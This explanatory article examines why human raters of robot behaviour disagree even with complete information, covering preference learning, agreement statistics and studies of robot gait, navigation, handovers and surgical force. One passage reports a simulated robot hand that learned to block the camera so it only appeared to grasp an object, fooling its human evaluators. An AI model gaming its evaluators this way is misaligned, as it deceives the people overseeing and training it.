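# Why human raters still disagree about robot behaviour when they can see everything

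## What does it mean to disagree about a robot with full information?

Engineers who build robots to work near people often rely on human raters, who score or compare robot behaviour, live or on a recording. Raters judge qualities that no single sensor measures, such as whether a movement was gentle, natural, socially appropriate or acceptably safe. Researchers use these judgements to compare robots and as training data, so that a robot learns to do what raters approve of. Raters often disagree about the same behaviour. Sometimes this is because some of them saw too little, but missing information cannot explain disagreement among raters who all have every observable fact.

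Suppose a robot arm hands a cup of tea to a seated man. Two raters, Anna and Ben, can watch the recording from every side and at any speed, with a readout of the forces at the robot's fingertips. The arm approaches slowly and stops well short of the man's chest. It releases the cup only when he pulls with a force of 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. No tea spills. Anna calls the handover gentle, but Ben doesn't, because the man had to tug. They agree on all the measurements, and another camera would not change either answer.

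Anna and Ben could disagree for several reasons. Ben may think "gentle" covers the effort the man has to make, while Anna thinks it covers only how the arm moves. Or both may count the tug, but Ben may tolerate less of it. Or Anna might agree with Ben if she saw the recording again next week. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but in every case the training data would contain only one "gentle" label and one "not gentle" label.

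### How raters' answers train a robot

Raters usually answer in one of two forms. One is a rating, which scores a single behaviour. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), a study of robots moving among pedestrians, asked participants to score top-down animations on five-point scales for qualities such as smoothness and friendliness. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) used a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1) because they cared more about detecting small differences than about repeatability.

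In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two behaviours is better or shows more of a quality. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) showed evaluators two videos of robots given the same starting conditions and instruction, hid which system was which, allowed ties and asked for a written reason. Having to write a reason made the answers more accurate, which suggests that some bad labels come from inattention.

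Many researchers prefer comparisons because people find them easier. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) describes an early handover system that learned to pass a water bottle using both scores and comparisons. *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (Gupte, Suissa and Edan, 2023) reports that the earlier work found absolute scores suited to obvious cases, such as outright failures, and comparisons easier for people to give. However, a comparison shows only which handover was gentler, not whether either was gentle. Anna and Ben could agree on every comparison and still disagree about the tea, if they differ only in how gentle a handover must be to count as gentle.

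The standard way to train on comparisons comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. A simulated robot tries out behaviour, and raters see pairs of clips of it, each one to two seconds long. They choose one clip, call the two equal or say that they cannot compare them. A reward model, which learns from human judgements to score behaviour, then adjusts its scores to fit the answers. Meanwhile, the robot learns by trial and error to raise its score, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. The raters were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, this procedure nearly matched training on the true objective in eight simulated tasks.

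The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score s(A) and behaviour B the score s(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater picks one handover over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If handover A scores 2 and handover B scores 1, the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if a rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random,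 because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

The formula therefore allows for conflicting answers only as the result of chance, so a lasting split between two groups of raters can produce the same numbers as one rater who wavers.

### What full information includes

A rater with full information has every observable fact that bears on the judgement. For robots, these facts start with the positions and speeds of the robot, the people and the objects at each moment. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues store nearly all of this for each robot journey in their dataset, along with the walls of the room and the robot's goal, but their raters saw a top-down video. Full information depends on what reaches the rater, so a complete dataset is not enough. The rater also needs enough views that nothing relevant is hidden, although the choice of viewpoint may sway a judgement even when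 it hides nothing.

When the robot touches someone, the rater also needs the contact forces. Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, built a humanoid that hands over a box and must detect when the person has really taken it. They fitted four fingers of each hand with sensors that estimate force in three directions, because cameras cannot measure forces or see contacts that the hands cover. Rating exercises often ignore this. *R2S-Eval* (2026) asked three annotators to compare robot videos on four criteria, including "Force / Effort Control", using only what the videos showed. The annotators could at best guess the force from the motion. Christiano and colleagues were more consistent. The tasks they borrowed penalised large motor torques, and they removed the penalty because a human viewer cannot see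 torques.

Finally, the rater has to know the robot's task and its circumstances. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. Delivering the drug matters more than being polite. A rater who does not know about the drug may mark the robot down for brushing past people, and would be right to do so if it were carrying laundry. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attached written contexts to their videos so that raters could judge the same movement under different circumstances.

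Which facts bear on the judgement depends on the question, and raters can disagree about which ones do. If Ben thinks that a loud motor makes a handover less gentle and Anna does not, they disagree about whether the evidence should include a sound recording. It is safest for an experimenter to supply every fact that any rater considers relevant, since raters who do not care about a fact can ignore it.

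### What it cannot include

However many sensors the laboratory installs, raters cannot observe some things that matter to a judgement, such as what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Anna may think that an earlier release would have dropped the tea in the man's lap, and Ben that it would have gone smoothly. A simulator can replay the scene with an earlier release, but the result depends on assumptions about how the man would have moved his hand. Raters who judge safety face this problem constantly, since a near miss is bad because of the accident that could have happened.

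Raters also can't observe how the contact felt to the person. A sensor records 15 newtons, but not whether that force was trivial or painful for the man's wrist. He can report this himself, as participants did when Marra and colleagues asked them to rate the comfort and safety of handovers they had just taken part in. His report is useful evidence, but it gives a rater only a description of the feeling.

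Finally, this definition of full information excludes the rater's values. Anna can learn that Ben dislikes tugging and still think the handover gentle, so their disagreement need not come from a fact she lacks. If values counted as missing facts, every disagreement would come from missing evidence by definition, and nobody could ask whether evidence resolves it.

### Four sources of disagreement

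**Missing evidence** is disagreement that would disappear if someone showed the raters the facts they lacked. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), the post that announced the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes the best-known robot example. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the human evaluators approved. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let evaluators judge depth. A rater with a side view would have disagreed with those evaluators, and showing them that view would have resolved the disagreement. But raters who all look through the same camera can agree and be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that the evidence was complete.

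**Inconsistency** means that a rater gives different answers when shown the same behaviour more than once. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues showed five of their control questions twice, and discarded the ratings of eight people whose two sets of answers matched very poorly. Raters can be inconsistent because they are tired, click carelessly, change their minds or find two behaviours almost equally good.

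An **underspecified criterion** is a rating question whose wording leaves open which features count, how to weigh them or where the threshold lies. Francis and colleagues warn that "social" navigation risks becoming a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that contains several concepts. They divide it into eight principles, including safety, comfort and politeness. A question can be underspecified even when it defines its terms. *Metrics vs Surveys* defined friendliness as the level of social disturbance a robot causes along its path. This definition doesn't establish whether a robot that stops and blocks a corridor disturbs people more than one that slips past them at close range, so two careful participants could rank these robots in opposite orders while both following the instructions.

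The usual remedy is an operational definition, a written rule that lets two people check a quality label in the same way. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers used such rules to grade successful robot runs as high, medium or low quality. When the task was to move one object near another, a medium-quality run could include at most one collision with surrounding objects. Rules like this make agreement easier, but they do not show that one collision is the right limit.

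**Differing standards** cause disagreement when raters understand the question the same way but want or tolerate different things. Gupte and colleagues had 30 people tune a robot's handover by repeatedly trying two versions and choosing one. Participants could vary the speed of the arm, the place of the handover and the pull needed to release the object (13 to 23 newtons). Their final settings differed. For example, 22 kept the handover in the centre, while the other eight moved it to the side of their dominant hand. Participants only had to say which version they preferred, so they had no quality word to interpret differently. Part of the spread may still be noise, because participants later did little better than guessing when telling their chosen location from a slightly altered one.

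A disagreement can have more than one of these sources, and a reward model normally cannot separate them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was, which objective the rater had in mind, or random error in the rater's judgement. Hidden context differs from missing evidence because the rater may know it, even though the reward model does not receive it.

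### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but often misleading. For example, in *TraceDance* (2026), which concerns software agents rather than robots, human annotators passed only 16.7% of the responses they checked, so a grader that failed every response without looking at it would agree with them 83.3% of the time.

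Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportion of answers. Suppose Anna and Ben judge 100 handovers:

| | Ben: gentle | Ben: not gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: gentle | 70 | 10 |
| Anna: not gentle | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. Each says "gentle" 80% of the time, so the proportion they would agree on by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the scale in *Intrarater and interrater reliability of three classifications for scapular dyskinesis in athletes*, a study of raters who classify shoulder-blade movement, 0.375 is only "fair".

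On a scale with several points, a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Weighted kappa therefore gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size. In the quadratic version, which Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues use, the penalty is the square of the gap, so ratings one point apart get a penalty of 1 and ratings four points apart get a penalty of 16. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. With only two possible answers, this gives the same result as before, 1 − 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.375.

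Kappa can also mislead, because when nearly all answers are the same, it can be close to zero even though raters mostly agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters checked hospital records and reached 97% agreement on one item, but kappa was just 0.027. A robot study that shows almost only smooth handovers could get a similarly low kappa from a few differing answers. It is therefore best to look at both percentage agreement and kappa.

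These figures describe inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different people's answers match. Intra-rater agreement is how closely one person's answers match when the same items are repeated. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking ten participants to choose the robot actions they preferred and repeating 20 scenes without telling them. The score is the share of individual selections that stayed the same, and it isn't corrected for chance. Participants picked 2.24 of five actions on average, so someone picking at random at that rate would repeat about half of the decisions.

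Researchers also use such scores to decide whose answers to keep. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues started with 34 raters who had answered all the control questions and kept 22, after dropping those who contradicted themselves and those whose answers were too far from the average. Dropping raters for being far from the average can also remove people who see the scene clearly and answer consistently but want something else from a robot, which makes the remaining raters look more united than the original group was.

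To find out where a disagreement comes from, we need to know how often raters agree with themselves as well as how often they agree with each other. If Anna and Ben share the same standard and each gives the wrong answer on a random 10% of viewings, each will repeat their own answer on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of clips, and they will also agree with each other on 82%. If they repeat themselves that often but agree with each other on only 65% of clips, random mistakes can't explain the 17-point gap. With full information, the gap has to come from the wording of the question or from what Anna and Ben want.

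## How far do raters agree when they can see the whole scene?

Researchers come closest to giving raters full information when they simulate the robot. A simulator stores the position of every limb, wall and person, so a video can show all of them with nothing hidden or out of frame. Raters watching such videos agree closely about which robot moves faster. They agree less about which one looks more human or how much a robot disturbs the people around it, and some pairs of raters differ far more than others. This suggests that seeing too little isn't the main reason raters disagree.

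### Walking robots

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *AlignDiff*, a system that changes how a simulated robot moves on request, for example by making it walk faster or more like a person. To train it, they paid 100 crowd workers to compare pairs of three-second videos. For a two-legged robot called Walker, the workers judged which clip showed higher speed, a longer stride, a higher torso, more reliance on the left leg and more "humanness". They could answer left, right or equal, and they had a written definition of each quality. Stride, for example, meant the greatest distance between the robot's feet. Humanness meant similarity to human behaviour, with falling, shaking and unstable standing counting against it.

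Each worker had labelled different videos, so Dong and colleagues could not compare the workers with one another. Three of them agreed to return, and each judged the same 100 randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the share of pairs on which all three gave the same answer.

| Quality | "Equal" answers left out | "Equal" answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 99% | 84% |
| Left-right leg preference | 97% | 79% |
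| Stride length | 93% | 81% |
| Torso height | 91% | 77% |
| Humanness | 86% | 72% |

Unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two, so 86% understates how often any two of these raters agreed. With only two possible answers, three raters either all agree or split two against one. In a split, one of the three possible pairs of raters still agrees. Average pairwise agreement on humanness is therefore:

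0.86 + 0.14 × 1/3 = 0.907, or about 91%

The same calculation gives more than 99% for speed. If "left" and "right" were equally common, two raters who guessed would agree half the time, and kappa would be (0.907 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.81, for humanness and about 0.99 for speed. Two of these raters labelling the same pair for humanness would still give a reward model conflicting answers about 9% of the time.

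The exact figures are uncertain because there are so few pairs. If all three raters agreed on 86 of 100 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 91%, and the range is wider if leaving out "equal" answers shrank the sample. Raters clearly agreed less on humanness than on speed, but the difference in agreement between humanness and torso height could be due to chance.

Leaving out "equal" answers also removes the closest calls, where raters are most likely to differ. When those answers are counted, unanimity falls by 12 to 18 points, and it is only five points higher for torso height than for humanness, even though torso height can be measured directly. Dong and colleagues checked the crowd workers' labels for torso height against the simulator. The labels were right in 98% of the cases where workers chose a side, but in only 84% of all cases. The workers could evidently see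 which torso was higher. They had more trouble deciding when a difference was too small to count, and the only guidance in the instructions was to choose "equal" if it was difficult to tell.

Dong and colleagues say raters disagree about humanness because it is abstract and people apply different criteria to it. Their written definition leaves room for this because it is enough to compare a robot that falls over with one that walks, but not two strange gaits that are both stable. When they set their trained Walker to medium humanness, it moved like a person with an injured leg, and at low humanness it took small, broken steps. A rater could reasonably call the limp very human because people limp, or mark it down because healthy people don't.

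As further support, they report that the model needed more labels to learn humanness than to learn the other qualities. Cutting the training set from 3,200 labels to 800 lowered its accuracy at predicting workers' humanness labels from 88% to 79%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the other qualities. But the same thing could happen if all the workers shared one complicated standard, or if each answered somewhat erratically. None of the three returning raters judged the same pair twice, so the test cannot distinguish different criteria from inconsistency.

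Agreement also depends on how different the clips are. In another test by Dong and colleagues, evaluators tried to sort three shuffled clips that the system had made at low, medium and high settings of one quality. For Walker's humanness, they found the intended order 93% of the time, compared with 17% for random sorting. For a more complex simulated humanoid, the figure was 73%. People thus agree enough about what human-like walking looks like to recognise large differences, so a study that uses only large differences will report high agreement.

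### Robots moving among people

*SocNav1* (Manso, Núñez and colleagues, 2020) used randomly generated rooms drawn from above. Each drawing shows a robot, walls, objects and people, with parallel lines joining people who are interacting with each other or with an object. Raters scored how much the robot disturbed the people in general, on a slider from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). Twelve raters produced 9,280 scores, and three of them rated enough of the same scenes for their scores to be compared.

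Manso and colleagues measured agreement with linear weighted kappa, which counts a gap of four steps four times as much as a gap of one. Across 522 shared scenes, kappa was 0.61, 0.71 and 0.71 for the three pairs of raters. When each rater scored 200 scenes twice, kappa between their first and second scores was 0.84, 0.76 and 0.81. Each rater therefore agreed more with themselves than with either of the others, which random slips alone would not explain.

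Some of this gap reflects how people use a slider. Raters 1 and 3 gave more extreme scores than rater 2, but each of the three scored about 320 of the 500 scenes above 50, the line between "acceptable" and "good". For a trainer who only needs to know whether a scene is above that line, the raters might agree more than their kappa implies, although they may not have put the same scenes above it. A rater's score was typically about 10 points from the average of the three.

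The drawings also do not show movement, so raters cannot tell whether a robot half a metre from someone's back is approaching or leaving. Raters who assumed different directions would disagree because of missing evidence.

Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues removed this problem in *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) with a second dataset, SocNav2, in which the robot and the people can move. Each clip lasts four seconds. The first three are shaded and provide context. Raters scored the robot's behaviour in the last second. They could see the robot's goal and replay a clip as often as they liked. They scored two statements from 0 to 100: that the robot does not disturb the people in the room, and that it moves efficiently towards its goal without disturbing them.

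For the statement about disturbance alone, average agreement between raters was 0.70 in SocNav2, where they could see motion, and 0.68 in SocNav1, where they could not. If the missing motion had caused much of the disagreement in SocNav1, the difference should have been larger. The comparison is rough, because the scenes and most likely the raters were different, and motion also gives raters more to disagree about, but there is no sign here that the missing motion was the main problem.

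Both teams gave raters guidelines as well as a question, telling them to score a robot lower the closer it came to people but to accept shorter distances in small, crowded rooms. Such rules make raters' scores more alike, even though both teams also encouraged raters to express their own opinions. The rules for collisions with walls and objects differed between the datasets. Manso and colleagues told raters to ignore these collisions because they are not a social matter, whereas Bachiller and colleagues told raters to score them 0. Two careful raters from different projects could therefore score the same bump against a wall at opposite ends of the scale.

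### Correcting for inconsistency

Four SocNav2 raters each scored 200 clips twice, and every pair of them had at least 609 clips in common. Their agreement with themselves, again as linearly weighted kappa, was:

| Statement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Efficient, with no disturbance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

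These figures can be used to estimate how well two raters would agree if neither ever made an accidental error. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the method for correlations in 1904.

Suppose that each of Anna's scores is the sum of her settled opinion and a random slip. When she scores the same clips again, her opinions stay the same and her slips change. The correlation between her two sets of scores, r(A), is then the share of the variation in her scores that comes from her opinions. Ben has a similar figure, r(B). Slips in either person's scores weaken the correlation between Anna and Ben, and if the slips are independent, the measured correlation is:

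measured agreement = agreement of opinions × √(r(A) × r(B))

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction:

agreement of opinions = measured agreement / √(r(A) × r(B))

For SocNav2, kappa can replace the correlations. On "no disturbance", raters 2 and 3 have a measured agreement of 0.85 and a self-agreement of 0.88 each. The corrected figure is 0.85 / √(0.88 × 0.88), or 0.97. For raters 1 and 4, it is 0.56 / √(0.83 × 0.81), or 0.68. The table applies the same correction to all six pairs.

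| Raters | No disturbance, measured | No disturbance, corrected | Efficient with no disturbance, measured | Efficient with no disturbance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
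| Mean | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

A real agreement score cannot exceed 1, so the value of 1.01 is a sign that the corrected figures are approximate. The correction holds for correlations but only approximately for kappa, partly because kappa also falls when one rater is stricter than another. Rounding and sampling add error to the inputs. The correction also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the opinion behind them. A rater who remembered the first answer and repeated it would look more consistent than they are, and the corrected figure would be too low.

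Even so, the pattern for "no disturbance" is clear. Raters 1, 2 and 3 agree closely once the correction has removed their slips. Rater 4 agrees much less with all of them, but repeats their own answers nearly as consistently as the others do. A careless rater's own answers would also have been inconsistent, so Rater 4 seems to judge disturbance in a stable way that the other three do not share. A model that predicts individual raters could in principle learn this way of judging, but a filter that drops raters far from the average would discard it.

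Kappa does not show what this stable difference is. Rater 4 may care about different features of the scene, such as how the robot approaches groups, or may be stricter throughout. If rater 4 scored every clip 20 points lower than rater 2, the two would rank the clips in the same order, but the gap would still lower their kappa.

Adding efficiency in the second statement lowered the average measured agreement from 0.70 to 0.66, largely because all four raters became less consistent in their own answers. Their average self-agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.74. After the correction, agreement is higher on the second statement than on the first, at about 0.90 against 0.82. Bachiller and colleagues suggest that the drop in measured agreement may be due to the nature of the question, since people can differ widely about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. That alone would have increased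 disagreement between raters without making each rater less consistent.

The uncorrected numbers show the same pattern. The gap between average self-agreement and average agreement with others is 0.15 on "no disturbance" and 0.07 on the combined statement. The drop in measured agreement is entirely among raters 1, 2 and 3, whose agreement with rater 4 stayed about the same.

The wording may explain why people found the second statement harder to answer consistently. Raters must give one score for two qualities, and the statement does not specify how much inefficiency should lower it. If a robot takes a long detour to avoid a conversation, Anna might give it 70 on Monday because it disturbed nobody, and 45 on Thursday because it wasted time. She would have no settled opinion about the trade-off. In that case, the underspecified criterion would look like inconsistency in the data, and the correction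 would remove its effect along with careless clicks. A low self-agreement score therefore does not prove that the rater was at fault.

A simpler explanation for the rise in corrected agreement may be that the second statement adds a fact on which raters probably agree, since it is easy to see whether a robot is heading for its goal. Raters may still differ about efficiency as Bachiller and colleagues describe, but the study's data do not show that they differ more about efficiency than about disturbance.

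The same correction for SocNav1 gives 0.76, 0.86 and 0.90 for its three pairs, with a mean of 0.84. So in both datasets, slips account for roughly half, or a little less, of the gap between measured and perfect agreement on disturbance. The rest comes from stable differences between people.

### When many features compete

Walker's raters found humanness the hardest quality to agree on, even though Walker has only two legs and a torso. A robot hand is more complicated. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated hands with 24 joints each that caught objects, opened doors and twisted caps off bottles. They asked five people to watch side-by-side videos of the same task and choose the more human-like one, or answer "Not Sure" if they saw no clear difference.

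The raters answered "Not Sure" in 51% to 62% of the trials that compared the original robot with one trained on their preferences. Two unsure raters give the same answer, so this isn't disagreement. But an agreement score that leaves out unsure answers, as in the first column of the Walker table, would cover less than half of these trials.

Raters were much more certain on some tasks than on others. After four rounds of training, they preferred the new behaviour in 74% of trials on a task with a pen and never preferred the old one. On a task of grasping and placing an object, they preferred the new behaviour in 26% of trials and the old one in 29%. These figures are rough, with about 30 trials per task, but they fit the finding from the sorting test with Walker that people mostly agree when the difference is large.

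Ding and colleagues also broke down the results of two tasks by rater. Most raters leaned the same way, though some leaned the other way. This is weak evidence that their tastes differed, because each rater saw a different random selection of videos and one may have happened to see better examples of a particular behaviour. To separate differences between raters from differences between videos, the study would have needed to show every rater the same pairs.

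A formula for human-likeness would make raters unnecessary, and Ding and colleagues tried one. They expected human-like movement to use little energy, so they trained some robot hands by penalising torque and energy use instead of using human preferences. The hands made fewer unnecessary movements but became stiff. In the bottle task, the fingers stayed almost straight and the robot never got the cap off. The researchers themselves judged the results unnatural, which suggests that low effort is at most part of what people look for in a human-like hand.

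Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, asked people what they look for. They trained a simulated robot arm on recordings of people tracing letters on a touchscreen. Then 21 new participants watched the arm write all 26 letters in upper and lower case. A thicker, more opaque line showed that the robot was pressing harder, so participants could see the contact force as well as the motion. They rated each letter on a slider from the original computer font to human writing, which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale.

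Ratings depended more on who was rating than on which letter the robot wrote. The average rating was 71.5. Averages for individual letters ranged from 57 (a capital F) to 84 (a small o), a span of 27 points. Averages for individual participants ranged from 50 to 96, a span of 46 points, although they had all watched the same 52 letters. If every rating had been drawn at random from one pool with the same overall spread, the letter averages would typically span about 22 points and the participant averages about 12. The actual span was therefore only slightly wider than chance would produce for letters, but almost four times as wide for participants.

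Participants rated each letter only once, so Kenan and colleagues could not measure how consistent each participant was. Random slips are still unlikely to explain the 46 points, since they mostly cancel out over 52 ratings. The participants must have differed in some stable way, either in how human they thought the writing was or in how they used the slider. A participant who never moves the slider to its end will have a lower average than one who often does, even if both would choose the same letter in every comparison.

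After the ratings, participants scored their agreement that each of four features had influenced them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean score was 3.7 for the position of the lines, 3.6 for the order of the strokes, 3.5 for the applied force and 2.8 for the speed, with standard deviations all about 1. The mean and spread for speed are possible only if some participants agreed that it had influenced them and others disagreed. The instructions allowed for this difference, because participants were told to judge a combination of the motion and the finished letter but not how to weigh the two.

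People can be wrong about what influenced them, so these answers do not prove that participants used different features. But they show how two people with the same complete view could give different scores. If the robot writes a perfectly shaped letter at an unnaturally even speed, someone who ignores speed has no reason to mark it down.

### Few raters and simple animations

The agreement scores above come from only three raters for Walker, three for SocNav1 and four for SocNav2, so one unusual rater can change the result. Without rater 4, average measured agreement on "no disturbance" in SocNav2 would be 0.80 instead of 0.70. Four people are too few to show whether raters like this one make up a quarter of the population or a fiftieth. The SocNav1 raters were also much alike. All twelve were middle-class residents of Spain between 22 and 45, three of them were researchers on the project,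 and the rest studied computer science. A more varied group would probably agree less.

The animations are another limitation. A person in SocNav1 is a blue shape seen from above, and the robot makes no noise. Leaving out noise, size and facial expressions could make raters agree more, because they have fewer details that they might weigh differently, or less, if they imagine the missing details for themselves. Manso and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe how people think they would feel in a situation, which may differ from how they would actually feel. They chose drawings partly so that they could include collisions without letting a real robot run into people.

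In *Perceived Appropriateness*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zhou (2025) had thirty participants each walk 7.5 metres along a narrow path marked on the floor and meet a real wheeled robot about 90 centimetres long. They did this eight times, in random order, while an operator steered the robot through scripted behaviours such as blocking the path, stopping suddenly or speeding up. Afterwards they watched two-second clips of their own encounters and scored how appropriate the robot's behaviour was, from −3 to 3.

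Three participants were disoriented and uncomfortable around the robot even when it stood still, while one tolerated everything it did. These reactions don't measure agreement, because each person rated their own encounters. Someone who steps aside early sees different behaviour from someone who walks straight at the robot. The stationary robot came closest to a shared scene, since it did the same for everyone, but Zhou points out that earlier encounters may have affected how people saw it. A participant whose path the robot had just blocked had more reason to be wary than one on a first walk, so some of the difference in reactions to the stationary robot may come from what each person had already seen.

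## Does measuring the force settle whether a robot was gentle?

A video can show how fast a robot moves and how close it comes to people, but not how hard it presses. A robot hand resting on someone's arm may look the same whether it pushes with 2 newtons or 10. Raters can look for dented skin or a flinch, but some skin dents more easily, and a nervous person may flinch at a light touch. Sensors can measure the force, but raters who have the readings can still disagree about which ones count as gentle.

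### What motion reveals about force

Surgeons who operate through a robot often can't feel the tissue, so they have to judge force from a camera image, much as raters do. *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons whose instruments let them feel the tissue applied 1.96 newtons on average, compared with 2.53 newtons for surgeons without this feedback. This suggests that surgeons could not tell from the image alone when they were using more force than they needed.

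Someone who watches a recording knows even less about the force, and the movement of the instruments may not help them judge it. *A generative force model for surgical skill quantification using sensorised instruments* (Straižys, Burke and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found no correlation between the forces on tissue and measures of motion.

An experiment with a computer model suggests the same. Kasa, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Assessing Surgeon Technical Skill*, recorded 72 surgeons and trainees tying knots around plastic tubing that stood in for a blood vessel. They trained a model to predict experts' scores from tracked hand movements and a photograph of the finished knot. On knots not used in training, its predictions correlated with the experts' scores at 0.95 for knot quality and 0.73 for efficient movement, but only 0.18 for careful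 handling of the tissue. Kasa and colleagues suggest that tracking only the hands missed what happened to the tubing. The test set had only 35 knots, tied by seven people.

*Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022) describes a study in which participants watched videos of a human hand, a robot hand, a mannequin's arm or a plastic tube touching a person's hand. They rated strokes of about 3 centimetres per second as the most pleasant. Viewers can see the speed of a stroke but can't feel its force, so a light stroke and a hard one at the same speed might look equally pleasant.

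### Five meanings of "gentle"

"Gentle" could mean that a touch has a low peak force, a slow onset or a low pressure, or that it does no damage or causes no alarm. Suppose a robot touches a patient's forearm in two ways. One is a tap, in which a narrow rubber fingertip reaches its peak force in 0.02 seconds and withdraws. The other is a press, in which a broad padded palm takes two seconds to reach its peak force.

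| | Tap | Press | Gentler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 3 N | 12 N | Tap |
| Average rise in force | 150 N per second | 6 N per second | Press |
| Contact area | 0.5 cm² | 10 cm² | |
| Average pressure at the peak | 6 N/cm² | 1.2 N/cm² | Press |
| Damage | None | None | Equal |
| Alarm | Depends on the patient | Depends on the patient | Unclear |

Anna will call the tap gentler if she goes by peak force, while Ben will choose the press if he goes by how suddenly the force arrives. They can still disagree after studying the table at length, because the question "Which touch was gentler?" doesn't specify which row matters most.

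An experimenter could instead ask which touch had the lower peak force. Anna and Ben would then agree, but a sensor could answer that question without them. Raters are useful only if gentleness involves something more than a single reading, such as a trade-off between several readings or the patient's reaction. Alarm in particular depends on the patient as well as the force. A tap may startle a dozing patient, while a patient who fears being held down may find the press worse.

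A force reading also depends on the sensor. Straižys and colleagues built a scalpel that records force 30 times a second, and only in the direction of the cut. A sensor with the same limits could miss any sideways force. It could also miss the entire rise of the tap, which takes less time than the gap between two readings. Raters shown a graph of its readings would still lack evidence.

### How surgeons rate the handling of tissue

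Surgical teachers have scored gentleness from video for years. A common scale, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), includes an item called "respect for tissue". Kasa and colleagues had three senior surgical residents use it to score 360 knots from 1 to 5. The residents had the video and a photograph of the finished knot, but no force readings. Each also scored 40 randomly chosen knots twice.

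Kasa and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the performances. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. The values in the last column of the table are corrected for inconsistency as in SocNav2 and averaged over the three pairs of raters.

| Item | Agreement between raters | Average agreement with themselves | Corrected agreement between raters |
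|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Time and motion | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Quality of final product | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Overall performance | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The residents agreed less on respect for tissue than on the quality of the knot, largely because each of them rated tissue less consistently. Correcting for that inconsistency nearly removes the difference. They may have been less consistent because they could examine the finished knot in the photograph but had to guess the force. Someone who has to guess may guess differently the next time, so missing evidence can look like inconsistency in the data.

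Force that video doesn't show can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the residents agreed no better on time and motion, which are fully visible. In *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of gallbladder operations, the two items with the lowest agreement out of 27 were about the surgeon's knowledge, not the handling of tissue. These studies do not show that surgeons disagree about gentleness more than about everything else, even though it may be the quality that video shows least well.

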